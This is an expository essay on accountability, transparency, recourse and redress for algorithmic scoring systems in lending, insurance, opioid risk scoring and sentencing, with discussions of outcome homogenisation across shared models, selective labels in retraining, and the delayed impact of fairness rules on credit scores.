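# Accountability and transparency of learned decision systems after their use in finance, medicine and law

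## People affected after a decision, and what is owed to them

A learned decision system is software that scores or classifies people using a rule fitted to past data, and that an organisation uses to make or support decisions about them. Lenders use such systems to estimate who will repay a loan, health insurers how much care a patient will need, and courts who will miss a hearing or commit another offence. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, and the supplier is the organisation that builds it or sells its scores. The decision subject is the person a decision is about, who may never see the system. Research on the accountability and transparency of these systems draws on computer science, law, public administration and human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people work with computers. Much of this research is about whether the person operating the system understands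 its output at the time. In lending, medicine and law, that person is usually an employee, and the decision affects somebody else, often later.

### Three people and a real case

This section uses three invented people as examples. One is a self-employed plasterer who asks a bank for a loan to replace a van. A loan officer enters the application, and the bank's software fetches a credit score computed by a credit bureau. The score is below the bank's cut-off, so the bank refuses the loan. The officer is finished in a few minutes, but the refusal affects the plasterer that day and for as long as there is work too far away to reach without a van.

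An 84-year-old patient is recovering from a broken hip in a nursing facility, and a health insurer is paying for the stay. An employee of the insurer enters the patient's age, diagnosis and living arrangements into a model, which predicts a stay of seventeen days. The insurer stops paying on the eighteenth day. The prediction first affects the patient more than two weeks after it is made, and the worst harm may come later, if the family's savings run out or the patient goes home too early and falls.

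Suppose a defendant is awaiting trial for theft. A court officer fills in a questionnaire, and an outside company's software turns the answers and the criminal record into a risk score. The officer puts the score in the defendant's file, where a judge reads it before deciding on bail. It is hard to say when the score affects the defendant. If the judge refuses bail, the defendant goes to jail at once. But the file stays open, and a lawyer or another judge may come across the score months later with no idea how it was produced.

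Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fractured a leg and an ankle in the spring of 2022. According to the insurance-industry critic Wendell Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and the family then paid for nearly a year of care until Lokken died. Lokken's estate and other patients are suing over nH Predict, a program that estimates how much care a patient will need by comparing them with similar patients. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) sets out their allegations that the insurer let the program's estimate override the treating physicians, and that injuries worsened and some patients died after the denials. Because insurers review this kind of care before or during treatment, a denial can end care already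 under way, leaving the patient to pay or go without.

No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that nurses and therapists working as "care coordinators" use nH Predict to help plan care, that they may approve coverage but not deny it, and that a physician reviews every case that could end in a denial. In both this account and the allegations, the person using the program is not the patient. naviHealth, the company behind the program, has belonged to the insurer's corporate group since 2020 and also serves other insurers, so supplier and deployer are not always as separate as they are for the loan applicant.

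### Effects beyond the moment of use

In their literature review *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?*, HCI researchers Eiband, Buschek and Hussmann (2021) observed that intelligent systems now take part in consequential financial, medical and legal decisions, and that their effects therefore "do not remain limited to a particular interaction situation". They urged their colleagues to consider the impact of their designs beyond the period of direct use. They made this point in one paragraph near the end of the review and did not measure any such effect.

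A refused loan can do more lasting harm than a bad film recommendation, because it changes what the applicant can earn and so what their next application will look like. If other banks rely on the same score, or on similar models or data, they will tend to refuse the same person, which researchers call outcome homogenisation. The refused applicant also never gets the chance to repay, so the bank's records will not show that the refusal was a mistake. This is one form of feedback loop, in which a system's decisions change the people or data on which it is later used or trained. An algorithm's effects on people, practices and institutions can continue even after it is removed, and these lasting effects are called its algorithmic imprint.

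Eiband and colleagues reviewed HCI papers to find out what terms such as transparency, explainability, scrutability and accountability implied about users, because researchers had been using them more or less interchangeably. They collected papers by theoretical sampling, a technique from qualitative social science in which researchers keep adding texts until new ones stop enriching the categories, rather than fixing the sample beforehand. They searched mainly the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery, began with the most cited work, and stopped at 222 papers. Two of the three researchers then coded the papers, concentrating on each one's motivation, contribution and conclusion, and extracted the questions users were assumed to have, such as why a system did something or how to correct its errors. They wrote these questions on cards and sorted them over several weeks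 into three categories: what users want to know, how they come to know it (by probing and correcting the system, or by receiving information from it), and what kind of knowledge they end up with.

Users want to know different things depending on what Eiband and colleagues call their mindset. Users with a utilitarian mindset want to predict and control the system for a practical end, like Airbnb hosts who try to work out the ranking their income depends on. Those with an interpretive mindset want to make sense of an experience, like a social media user who wonders why certain friends' posts never appear. Those with a critical mindset are concerned with norms, ethics and law, and ask whether the decision is fair or why the developers built the system this way.

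People can ask whether a system should be relied on at all without operating it, and the answers need not help anyone operate it. Eiband and colleagues accordingly say that a critical mindset may be separate from use. A self-employed plasterer applying for a loan can question the bank's reliance on a credit score without having seen the loan officer's screen. A journalist can do the same, and a defendant's sister can question a system used in the trial two years later. They also need a different kind of knowledge. Output knowledge is knowing why the plasterer's score was 580, process knowledge is knowing how the model computes scores in general, and interaction knowledge is knowing how to correct an entry on the screen. "Meta" knowledge covers what lies outside any interaction: who developed the system, in what circumstances, and how they have changed it since. The plasterer would need meta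 knowledge to find out whether anyone ever tested the score on self-employed people.

The three mindsets offer only limited support here because they are inferred from what researchers assumed about users. Eiband and colleagues acknowledge that the questions in such work do not always come from actual users, and they did not interview any refused borrowers. They also took what they call a pragmatic view, that an explanation is valuable if it helps people use a system in better ways. That test is sensible for a fitness app, but it gives no guidance about a patient whose nursing care has stopped and who never used the system. The critical mindset allows for the patient's questions but leaves open who has to answer them.

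### Who must answer, and to whom

Many writers on AI take their definition of accountability from the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article about the institutions of the European Union. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

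In the loan applicant's case, the actor is the bank, which chose the cut-off and refused the loan. The credit bureau may also be an actor, since the fault may lie in its data. *No One to Blame* (2026), a paper on AI agents, adopts Wieringa's (2020) extension of the definition, which allows for several actors and several kinds of forum. The forum has to be a specific body, such as a financial ombudsman, a regulator or a court. The applicant can start the process by complaining, but an applicant acting alone will seldom be able to make the bank answer.

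The account is the bank's explanation to that forum of what the score was, what went into it and why the bank considers its cut-off defensible. A press release about responsible lending would not qualify, because Bovens requires an obligation to come forward and a specific forum to address. The ombudsman then passes judgement, for example by finding that the bank relied on a debt the applicant had paid off years before. The consequence might be an order to reconsider, compensation, a fine or, less formally, an embarrassing story in the press. The forum need not impose the consequence itself. Bovens points out that many ombudsmen have no power to impose sanctions but can still be very effective in getting people redress.

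A forum also needs standards to judge by, and *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, treats them as a separate element of accountability. Everyone can agree that a bank should not count a debt that no longer exists, but it is harder to agree on whether the bank may count an applicant's postcode. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, warned that accountability will not settle such questions, because it mainly serves to check conduct against principles that people have already settled in some other way.

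Who is entitled to ask for an account of a decision also matters. Lechterman borrows a distinction from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron between agent accountability, which someone owes to the party that delegated a task, and forensic accountability, which concerns responsibility for wrongs under general moral and legal standards. For example, Grant and Keohane found the World Bank remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. A credit bureau can easily be in the same position. It satisfies the bank if its scores predict default as well as its contract promises, but that does not help an applicant whose file lists a debt in error. *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (2025) likewise separates the principal, who delegates, from the forum, who judges. For a patient with a US Medicare Advantage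 plan, the principal is the federal government, which delegates coverage to a private insurer, and the forum may be an appeals body or a court.

Lechterman holds that anyone an AI system treats badly has a right to an explanation of what happened and to a remedy, but adds that a system cannot realistically be accountable to anyone else if it is not accountable even to its designers and operators. That seems right, but it does not follow that satisfying the operators is enough.

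### The dispute over the word

Scholars have complained for decades that "accountability" has too many meanings. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review by Kaba that found 113 distinct conceptions of it in 217 articles on non-governmental organisations alone. *'Accountability'* (Mulgan, 2000) traces how the word spread from its core sense, calling someone to account for their actions, to officials' inner sense of duty, responsiveness to public wishes and even dialogue among citizens. The worry is that these wider uses make external scrutiny seem less important. *Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) proposes keeping two senses but studying them separately: accountability as a virtue, a praiseworthy quality of an organisation, and accountability as a mechanism through which a forum can hold an actor to account. The word is also useful for public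 relations. Bovens cites a survey by Dubnick that found it in the titles of between 50 and 70 bills in each two-year term of the US Congress from 2001 to 2006, though most of those bills barely mentioned it again.

For people in the applicant's position, accountability is more useful in the sense of a mechanism, because one can check whether the bank had to answer for its decision, to whom, and with what at stake. Whether the bank is accountable in character is harder to check, and the bank's own description of itself is not reliable evidence.

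But Lindberg (2013) attacked the actor-and-forum definition too, as "reinventing the wheel and giving it a new name", and complained that it blurs the difference between accountability and other limits on power. On Lindberg's account, as Cranefield and Oren summarise it, the right to demand justification comes from having transferred some decision-making power to the other party, as voters do to a government. The plasterer transferred no power to the bank, nor did the defendant to the company that sells the risk score. If delegation is essential, both must depend on regulators and courts that act for the public. Bovens expressly allows forums, including courts, that never delegated anything to the actor, which suits decision subjects better.

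Scholars also disagree about whether accountability requires sanctions. Some think it is enough for the actor to report, justify and debate its conduct. Bovens replies that the possibility of consequences, even if none follow, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, says more bluntly that there is no accountability without a sanction. Kun's model is Magna Carta, which in 1215 let a body of twenty-five barons hear of offences by the English king, claim redress and, if necessary, use force. An ombudsman has gentler means, but a bank that could ignore the ombudsman without consequence would have little reason to respond.

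### Transparency, explanation, recourse and contestability

People often use the terms transparency, explanation, recourse and contestability in place of accountability, but they mean different things. Transparency is the availability of information about a system's existence, data, workings, outputs and history to people who need it. A bank is transparent when it publishes the name of the bureau whose scores it buys and the share of applicants it refuses. An explanation is an account of why the system or the deployer reached one decision, such as a letter from the bank saying that two missed payments lowered the applicant's score below the cut-off. Legal rights to such a letter vary. Recourse is a change the applicant can make to get a favourable decision in future, such as paying down a credit card and applying again in six months. Contestability is the ability to challenge the past decision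 and have somebody review and reverse it. For example, the applicant shows that the missed payments belong to a stranger with the same name, and an authorised employee grants the loan.

A person can have one of these protections and badly need another. Recourse does not challenge the refusal, so it does little for someone whose file is wrong. It is almost useless to a patient who cannot become younger or less injured to qualify for more days of care. Contestability may do little for an applicant whose file is accurate but whose income is too low.

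A decision can cause a loss even if it is later overturned. If an insurer stops paying for a patient's care and resumes six weeks later after a successful challenge, the family has still paid for those six weeks. Redress means correction, compensation or restoration for people harmed by past decisions. Gibbons, whose work on public services Cranefield and Oren discuss, adds sanctions on those responsible and a guarantee of non-repetition through better rules, training and monitoring. The guarantee is needed because refunding one family does not protect the next patient.

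### Information that nobody can act on

Bovens regards transparency as necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because information can be public without any particular forum examining it. Suppose the bank publishes its entire scoring rule online. The applicant works through it, finds that the stranger's missed payments lowered the score by forty points, and writes to the bank. If no ombudsman, regulator or court can make the bank respond, it may file the letter without replying, and the applicant still has no van.

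Publicity can itself be a consequence. Bovens counts a ruined public image among the informal consequences an actor may face. Kun, drawing on a review of 435 AI auditing tools by Ojewale and colleagues, treats the stage when auditors report their findings to an audience as the point where sanctions enter. But publicity works best when a pattern is large enough for a newspaper or campaign group to take up, and a single error in one person's credit file seldom is.

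A forum can also do little without information, which the actor usually holds. This is why there is interest in reviewability, which means keeping records that let an outsider reconstruct how a decision was made. The nH Predict case gives some idea of what a forum can obtain. In its 2025 opinion, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota noted that the insurer denied any use of the program. By February 2026, UnitedHealth Group was describing to the same court how naviHealth's care coordinators use it. The two statements are compatible if the earlier denial concerned only coverage decisions. The company still objected to producing material on how naviHealth had designed the program and on an internal "AI Review Board". In March, a magistrate judge largely sided with the patients, granting their requests wholly or partly in six of seven categories, according to the Becker's article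 *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

A patient who only wrote to ask for those documents would be unlikely to get them. But the lawsuit has been slow. It began in November 2023, after Lokken had died, and the docket kept by Georgetown Law showed no final judgment as of 18 September 2026.

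## How one score enters many later decisions

Suppose a phone company tells a credit bureau that the plasterer missed two payments. The bureau adds them to the plasterer's file, computes a score and sells it to the bank. The loan officer sees the score, and the bank keeps a copy with the refused application. Next month a van-leasing firm may buy a score based on the same two payments. If a stranger with the same name was the one who missed the payments, all four organisations have records affected by the mistake, and the plasterer may know only about the bank.

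### From a missed payment to a stored score

*SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) describes how SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, calculates its scores, based on the judgments in four lawsuits over how much the bureau must explain. SCHUFA sorts its data into types, such as past defaults, credit applications in the previous year, the amount of credit in use and the length of the credit history. It then matches each person with groups of people who had similar data in the past, and calculates a probability for a particular purpose. In 2023 the four claimants received letters listing the scores that SCHUFA had sent to its customers over the previous twelve months, with dates and values. Such a list helps someone who has found an error to see how far it has spread, but it omits scores sent before those twelve months.

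The data behind a credit score can last much longer than the score itself. Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, a credit bureau may generally report negative items for seven years and bankruptcies for ten. A consumer who finds a mistake can dispute it with the bureau, which normally has 30 days to investigate and must delete or correct anything it cannot verify. Scores computed after a correction use the corrected file.

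When a credit bureau deletes an item from a consumer's report, copies it has already sent out do not change. US lenders must keep a consumer's application, and the information they used to assess it, for 25 months after announcing the decision. If the consumer asks, the bureau must tell anyone who received the report in the past six months about the deletion, or in the past two years if the recipient was an employer. European data protection law requires an organisation that corrects personal data to inform each recipient, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Neither notification rule requires the lender to reconsider the loan.

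### An overdose score in the medical record

Suppose the surgeon sends the patient with the broken hip home with opioid painkillers, and a family doctor and then a pain clinic later prescribe more. In the United States, pharmacies report such prescriptions to a state prescription drug monitoring programme, a database that doctors and pharmacists check for signs of misuse. According to Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023), the company's NarxCare software automatically analyses this data and gives clinicians scores and charts. One score, the Overdose Risk Score, ranges from 0 to 999 and is meant to indicate the risk of accidental death from an overdose.

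*Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring* (Wang, Stofer and colleagues, 2026) lists the inputs that Bamboo Health has published. These inputs include the total opioid dose over one and two years, the number of prescribers over 180 days and two years, and the number of pharmacies. The patient's three prescribers therefore count as three, whether they were making an orderly handover of care or the patient was shopping around for drugs. The company fitted the score by logistic regression, a standard method that weights each factor to estimate a probability. Its data came from one Midwestern state and covered more than 5,000 people who had died of accidental overdoses and 500,000 who had not.

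Wang and colleagues tried to rebuild the model with Californian prescription data and a national set of insurance claims. Bamboo Health had reported a precision of 0.75, meaning that three-quarters of the people the model flagged had the outcome. The rebuilt models' precision was between 0.01 and 0.32. The original figure could still be right, because the rebuilt models predicted treatment for opioid addiction or a recorded diagnosis instead of death, and the company may use steps it has not published. But a doctor who sees the score cannot independently check the reported precision.

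The score reaches many doctors. *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* (McElfresh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that 44 of the 54 US monitoring programmes use NarxCare, while *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* gives 52. Wang and colleagues count statewide integration in only "over 20 states", so the figures may not measure the same thing. The data also moves between systems. *Interstate PDMP Access and Data Sharing Alignment* (2021) argues for sharing it across state lines and feeding it into electronic health records, regional health exchanges and pharmacy software.

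How long the prescriptions remain on file depends on the state. Oregon destroys personal information after three years, according to the Oregon Health Authority's page *Unauthorized Access/Improper Disclosure*. South Dakota also keeps records for three years and deletes older ones twice a year (*Data retention, S.D. Admin. R. 20:51:32:11*), while Maryland must keep them for five (*Summary of 2020*, 2021). Bamboo Health tells clinicians that a NarxCare report covers only two years of prescriptions. A prescription therefore drops out of new reports before any of these states deletes it.

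Once a hospital has copied a score into its own records, researchers can use it to study other outcomes. *Exploration of Overdose Risk Score and Postoperative Complications and Health Care Use* took knee-surgery patients' scores from their electronic medical records and compared them with complications after the operation. *Preoperative NarxCare overdose risk scores greater than 100* (Khan, Emara and colleagues, 2026) examined how 5,424 patients fared a year after a hip replacement, and linked scores above 100 to smaller improvements and less satisfaction. Patients who filled a painkiller prescription had little reason to expect that it would count towards a forecast of their satisfaction with a new hip. The result gives a cautious surgeon a reason to consider turning high scorers away, but it does not show that surgeons do so, because all of these patients had the operation.

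To correct an error, a patient has to find out which organisation made it. Bamboo Health refers patients to the state programme if they think their prescription data is wrong. In New Jersey the patient must write to the pharmacy, whose procedure must cover the exact change requested, the reasons for it and documents proving the error (*N.J. Admin. Code § 13:45A-35.12*). Once the pharmacy has corrected its report, a fresh query should produce a new score. A hospital's notes may still contain the old score, along with a doctor's remark based on it, such as "high overdose risk".

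If a doctor refuses treatment because of an overdose score based on correct data, Bamboo Health advises the patient to discuss the refusal with the doctor. The company says that nobody should refuse medicine solely because of the score, and it denies that the score works like a credit score. Yet McElfresh and colleagues found that the company's user guides recommend specific actions for different score ranges, while its marketing says the score is only for "raising awareness". They also found that nobody had evaluated how the score affects patients' health.

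### A prison service's score at sentencing

Criminal courts have reused scores more openly. COMPAS is a commercial tool that, like the one used on the defendant awaiting trial, scores a person's risk of committing another offence. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections was meant to use it when deciding on treatment, supervision and parole, but the scores also went into the reports that judges read before sentencing.

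ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) describes the case of Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. The prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in county jail. The judge saw Zilly's high COMPAS scores, rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison. At a later hearing Tim Brennan, who had helped create COMPAS, testified that it was not designed for sentencing, and the judge cut the term to 18 months. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to keep seeing the scores, provided that the report carries written warnings, including one about the tool's original purpose.

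A high score can be a good reason to offer somebody drug treatment or closer supervision but a poor reason to lengthen a sentence. Wisconsin law also lets the Department of Corrections reuse the presentence report, including any score it quotes, for prison programmes, parole and research. If the defendant awaiting trial for theft later gets a wrongly recorded conviction removed from a court database, somebody still has to recalculate the score and replace it in every report that quotes it. The underlying record may never expire, because the seven-year limit on US background reports does not apply to convictions.

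### The same people refused by everyone

So far, the plasterer's trouble comes from one wrong entry that several organisations share. Outcome homogenisation can also affect someone whose file is accurate if the organisations share a model. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) argues that organisations share models because few can afford to build their own systems.

Suppose three lenders each refuse 20% of the same 1,000 applicants. If their decisions are independent, the share refused by all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or eight people. If they use the same model and the same cut-off, all three refuse the same 200 people, 25 times as many. Each lender refuses 200 applicants either way, so no lender could detect the difference from its own figures.

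Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, made this ratio into a measure of outcome homogenisation. For *k* decision-makers with refusal rates *r*₁ to *r*ₖ, it is

H = (share of people refused by all *k*) ÷ (*r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₖ).

Independent decisions would produce a value of 1, and higher values mean that refusals fall on the same people more often than they would if the decisions were independent. Bommasani and colleagues applied the same formula to errors in their experiments.

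A higher ratio doesn't always mean that more people are shut out. If the three lenders each refused only 5% of applicants, identical models would give a ratio of 400, although fewer people would get no loan than in the first example. A high ratio can also have an innocent cause. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 applicants have no income and every lender sensibly refuses them, and each lender also independently refuses 100 of the other 900. About 101 people then get no loan, and the ratio is almost 13 without any shared model. The ratio shows that refusals coincide, but someone still has to check whether they were mistaken.

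### Evidence from shared models

The early experiments gave some support to the idea that sharing causes homogenisation. Bommasani and colleagues trained models for different tasks either on the same sample of people or on separate samples from the same source, using datasets that included census data and 1,000 German credit contracts. Sharing the sample generally raised the homogenisation ratio, while error rates stayed nearly the same. Sharing a pretrained model had mixed effects, and in one test with photographs it lowered the ratio. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined nine commercial systems for recognising speech, facial expressions and the tone of a text. When one system improved, on average only 10% of the improvement came on cases that its competitors had also got wrong, so the gains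 mostly went to people whom another system already served.

Newer language models show the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to the same 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if different companies had made the models. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, and simulated firms that each interviewed the top-rated quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each chose a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been independent, only about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have got none. Some of the CVs may have suited none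 of the jobs, so part of the gap may not be error.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tried to find when in training this agreement arises. They tested ten openly available language models, each from a different provider, before and after post-training. Before post-training, a model has only learned to predict text; post-training teaches it to follow instructions and answer well. Each model chose between two invented job candidates in each of 76 occupations. The researchers varied one candidate's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, sex or age, and repeated every choice 20 times. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more often than not. Post-training raised the share of excluded candidates from 5.6% to 17.3%.

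Most of that rise occurred because the post-trained models gave more weight to relevant qualifications (skills, degrees and job history) and so agreed more about who was the weaker candidate. But eight of the ten models also became less favourable to older candidates, and after post-training the models excluded 20.1% of the older group and 14.5% of the younger. An older applicant who faced this bias at one employer would often face it again at another, even if the second employer had bought a different model. The models were fairly small and were given short profiles instead of full CVs, so the percentages may not apply to real recruitment.

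*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data on about 4.2 million real job applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The data came from pymetrics, a company that had applicants play online games and used the results to decide whether to recommend them. The company reused an applicant's results for 330 days, so one poor performance could affect later applications throughout that period. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% were recommended for none, and of those who applied for ten, 4% were recommended for none. Both figures were higher than independent decisions would produce.

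For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed another team's experiment, in which about 83,000 invented applications were sent to 108 large US firms. The share rejected everywhere was close to what would be expected if the firms had decided independently. This suggests that the shared supplier caused the excess among pymetrics applicants, although the two datasets covered different jobs, countries and stages of hiring. Bommasani and colleagues also had pymetrics run 939 of its applicants through 495 of its models. At least 52 models recommended each applicant, so all of them could pass somewhere, but only if they applied to the right employers. In a simulation where people applied somewhat more widely than they really had, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if decisions had been independent.

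### When a shared score helps

The usual alternative to a shared score has been a person's judgement, which could be much worse. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022), in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, recall that loan officers once decided largely on their own view of an applicant, and that some lenders required single women to find a man to co-sign a mortgage. Lenders argue that scoring has given minority applicants more access to credit than other methods, and Kumar and colleagues find the argument credible. This is a good reason to prefer a score to a prejudiced loan officer, but a weaker reason for every bank to use the same score, because a second model that makes different errors might approve a good borrower whom the first had rejected.

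Human judgements can also coincide. When Toups and colleagues compared dermatologists with software on photographs of skin conditions, the doctors' results were more homogeneous overall. However, the software's results were more homogeneous on darker skin than on lighter skin, while the doctors' were not, so patients with darker skin had less to gain from trying a second program.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, dispute that sharing a model shuts more people out. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without work whichever algorithms the firms use. A candidate whom the first firm ranks second may well get the job at the next firm, because the top candidate has already been hired. This is convincing where the number of places is fixed. Hedden and Raghavan accept that the result changes if each firm takes everyone above a fixed score,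 but they object that this assumes there are more jobs when firms use different algorithms. In lending, the assumption is often reasonable. A bank that refuses an applicant who scores below 580 does not give that loan to the next person in the queue. Similarly, a pharmacist who turns away a patient has no fixed number of prescriptions to fill. In these cases, a shared score with a fixed cut-off can increase the number of people refused everywhere.

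Even when the number of places is fixed, a shared model changes who benefits. In another simulation by Kim and colleagues, 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs. When all the firms used one model instead of varied models, the applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better, because the favourites had several offers to choose from, but the firms hired fewer of the best applicants. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, had proved that this can happen even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives for each firm on its own. Greater accuracy can still outweigh this effect. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, firms did best with the newest models, which made similar mistakes but fewer of them.

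Hedden and Raghavan also suggest that discrimination is easier to find and remove when everyone relies on one algorithm. The pymetrics data only partly supports this. The research was possible because one supplier held the records of 156 employers. But the supplier's own researchers had pooled all the applications and found no racial gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under US guidelines. Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately and found such a gap for Black applicants in 10.6% of positions.

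The case for a shared score is strongest when somebody has tested it on the people it will be used on. McElfresh and colleagues contrast NarxCare with STORM, which the US veterans' health service uses to identify patients at risk of overdose or suicide. STORM's developers tested it on 1,135,601 patients, nearly all the veterans to whom the service had prescribed opioids in 2010. Later randomised studies examined its effect on care. The tests showed that STORM predicts less well for veterans who are older, non-white or female, and the service has been working to reduce those gaps.

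## How decisions alter the data later models learn from

Suppose the bank replaces its scoring model every year with one fitted to its latest loans. The new model cannot learn from the plasterer's application, because the bank refused it and will never know whether the plasterer would have repaid. Similarly, when a court keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody can observe whether that defendant would have come back for the hearing. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because the outcome, or label, exists only for people who received a particular decision.

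### Refused applicants leave no repayment record

Doctors confirm a diagnosis only in the patients they decide to test, so estimates of a diagnostic method's accuracy can be wrong for untested patients. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on diagnosing heart disease, traces this problem to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983 on verification bias.

Retraining a lending model tends to correct errors that lead to loans, but errors that lead to refusals can last indefinitely because the bank never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid. Suppose a bank lends to anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 80%. Its model puts newly qualified lawyers at 90% when the truth is 60%, and self-employed tradespeople at 60% when the truth is 90%. The bank lends to the lawyers, four in ten default, and next year's model corrects the estimate. The bank lends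 to no tradespeople, so it gets no new data to correct the other estimate. Its default rate still improves, which makes the model look better than it is.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, proved that retraining a model on accepted cases can lead to the worst of its possible settings. In their example, every applicant would repay. One-tenth of the applicants have a feature *x* = 1 and the rest have *x* = −1. The model estimates the chance of repayment as 1/(1 + e^(−*θx*)), where *θ* is its only adjustable number and lies between 0 and some maximum. The bank lends when the estimate is at least one half.

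A model fitted to everybody's outcomes would set *θ* to 0, and the bank would lend to everybody. But if *θ* starts even slightly above 0, the bank lends only to the tenth of applicants with *x* = 1. They all repay, so retraining on their records sets *θ* to its maximum. If that maximum is 4, the retrained model gives the accepted tenth a 98% chance of repaying and the refused nine-tenths a 2% chance.

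The example is artificial, because the model is so crude that raising its estimate for one group lowers its estimate for the other. A real lender's model would have more freedom to adjust the two estimates separately. Still, more data of the same kind would not fix the problem, since the proof already assumes unlimited records of accepted applicants.

Lenders have long tried to estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes several versions of this "reject inference". Some give extra weight to accepted applicants who resemble the refused ones, and others extend the pattern found among accepted applicants to lower scores. Weighting helps little if the bank applies a strict cut-off, because then it has accepted nobody who scored below it. Extending the pattern works only if the pattern also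 holds at scores where the bank has no data.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail when past decisions determine which outcomes are recorded, even if the data includes everything the decision-makers knew. They suggest using cases on which experts consistently agree to fill in some of the missing outcomes. This is reasonable if the experts agree because they are right, but they may also agree because they share a bias. For example, lenders may have been very consistent in requiring single women to find a male co-signer.

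Valdrighi and colleagues also simulated a lender that retrained its model 400 times, with 100,000 applicants in each round. When the lender trained only on accepted applicants, it ended up further from the model it would have reached with everyone's outcomes. A method that reused data from earlier rounds did almost no better. Another method got closer. For each refused applicant, it calculated the highest and lowest plausible chance of repayment from the most similar accepted applicants, then fitted the model to the worst case in that range. To use this method, the lender must know how sharply the chance of repayment can change between similar applicants, which it cannot learn from its accepted loans alone.

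### What a loan does to the next score

Accepting an applicant reveals the outcome, but it also changes the applicant. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, built a model of this delayed impact. Each applicant has a credit score and a chance *p* of repaying. In their simulations, a repayment adds 75 points to the score and a default removes 150, so the expected change from a loan is

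75*p* − 150(1 − *p*) = 225*p* − 150.

This is positive only if *p* is above two-thirds. Suppose the bank earns 1 when a borrower repays and loses 4 when a borrower defaults. Its expected profit is

*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 4,

which is positive only if *p* is above 0.8. The two thresholds differ because a default costs the bank four times what a repayment brings in, but costs the borrower only twice as many points as a repayment adds.

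| Chance of repayment | Expected change in score | Bank's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +52.5 | +0.5 |
| 75% | +18.75 | −0.25 |
| 50% | −37.5 | −1.5 |

A bank that maximises profit refuses the applicant in the middle row, although the loan would raise that applicant's score on average. Of four such applicants, three would repay and gain 75 points, and one would default and lose 150. When the chance of repayment is below two-thirds, a loan would, on average, lower the applicant's score and lose the bank money. If the bank loses 10 on each default instead of 4, its threshold for lending rises to about 91%, and it refuses more people whose scores would have risen on average.

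Liu and colleagues used the model to examine two rules meant to protect a disadvantaged group. Demographic parity requires the bank to lend to the same share of each group, while equality of opportunity requires it to lend to the same share of those in each group who would repay. They proved that either rule can raise the disadvantaged group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. They also proved that a bank that maximises profit never lowers the group's score if it requires a higher chance of repayment than borrowers need for a loan to help them on average. With the figures above, the bank lends only when that chance is above 80%, well over the two-thirds that borrowers need. A rule that forces the bank to lend more widely can include people whose chance is below two-thirds.

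"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" simulates lending using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. When the bank lost four times as much on a default as it gained on a repaid loan, demographic parity led it to lend so widely to Black applicants that their average score fell, while equality of opportunity did not. When the bank lost ten times as much, neither rule lowered the average. The scores and repayment rates are real, but the bank's gains and losses and the changes in score after repayment or default are assumed, so the simulation does not show what any bank's policy did to its customers.

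Fairness rules can still help despite this result. If a bank underestimates a disadvantaged group's chances of repaying, it lends the group too little, and Liu and colleagues showed that a rule requiring more loans is then more likely to help. Selective labels can cause this kind of underestimate. Liu and colleagues also considered letting the bank aim directly at raising the group's scores while giving up a limited amount of profit. In the example, the bank would lower the chance of repayment it requires from 80% towards two-thirds, but no further.

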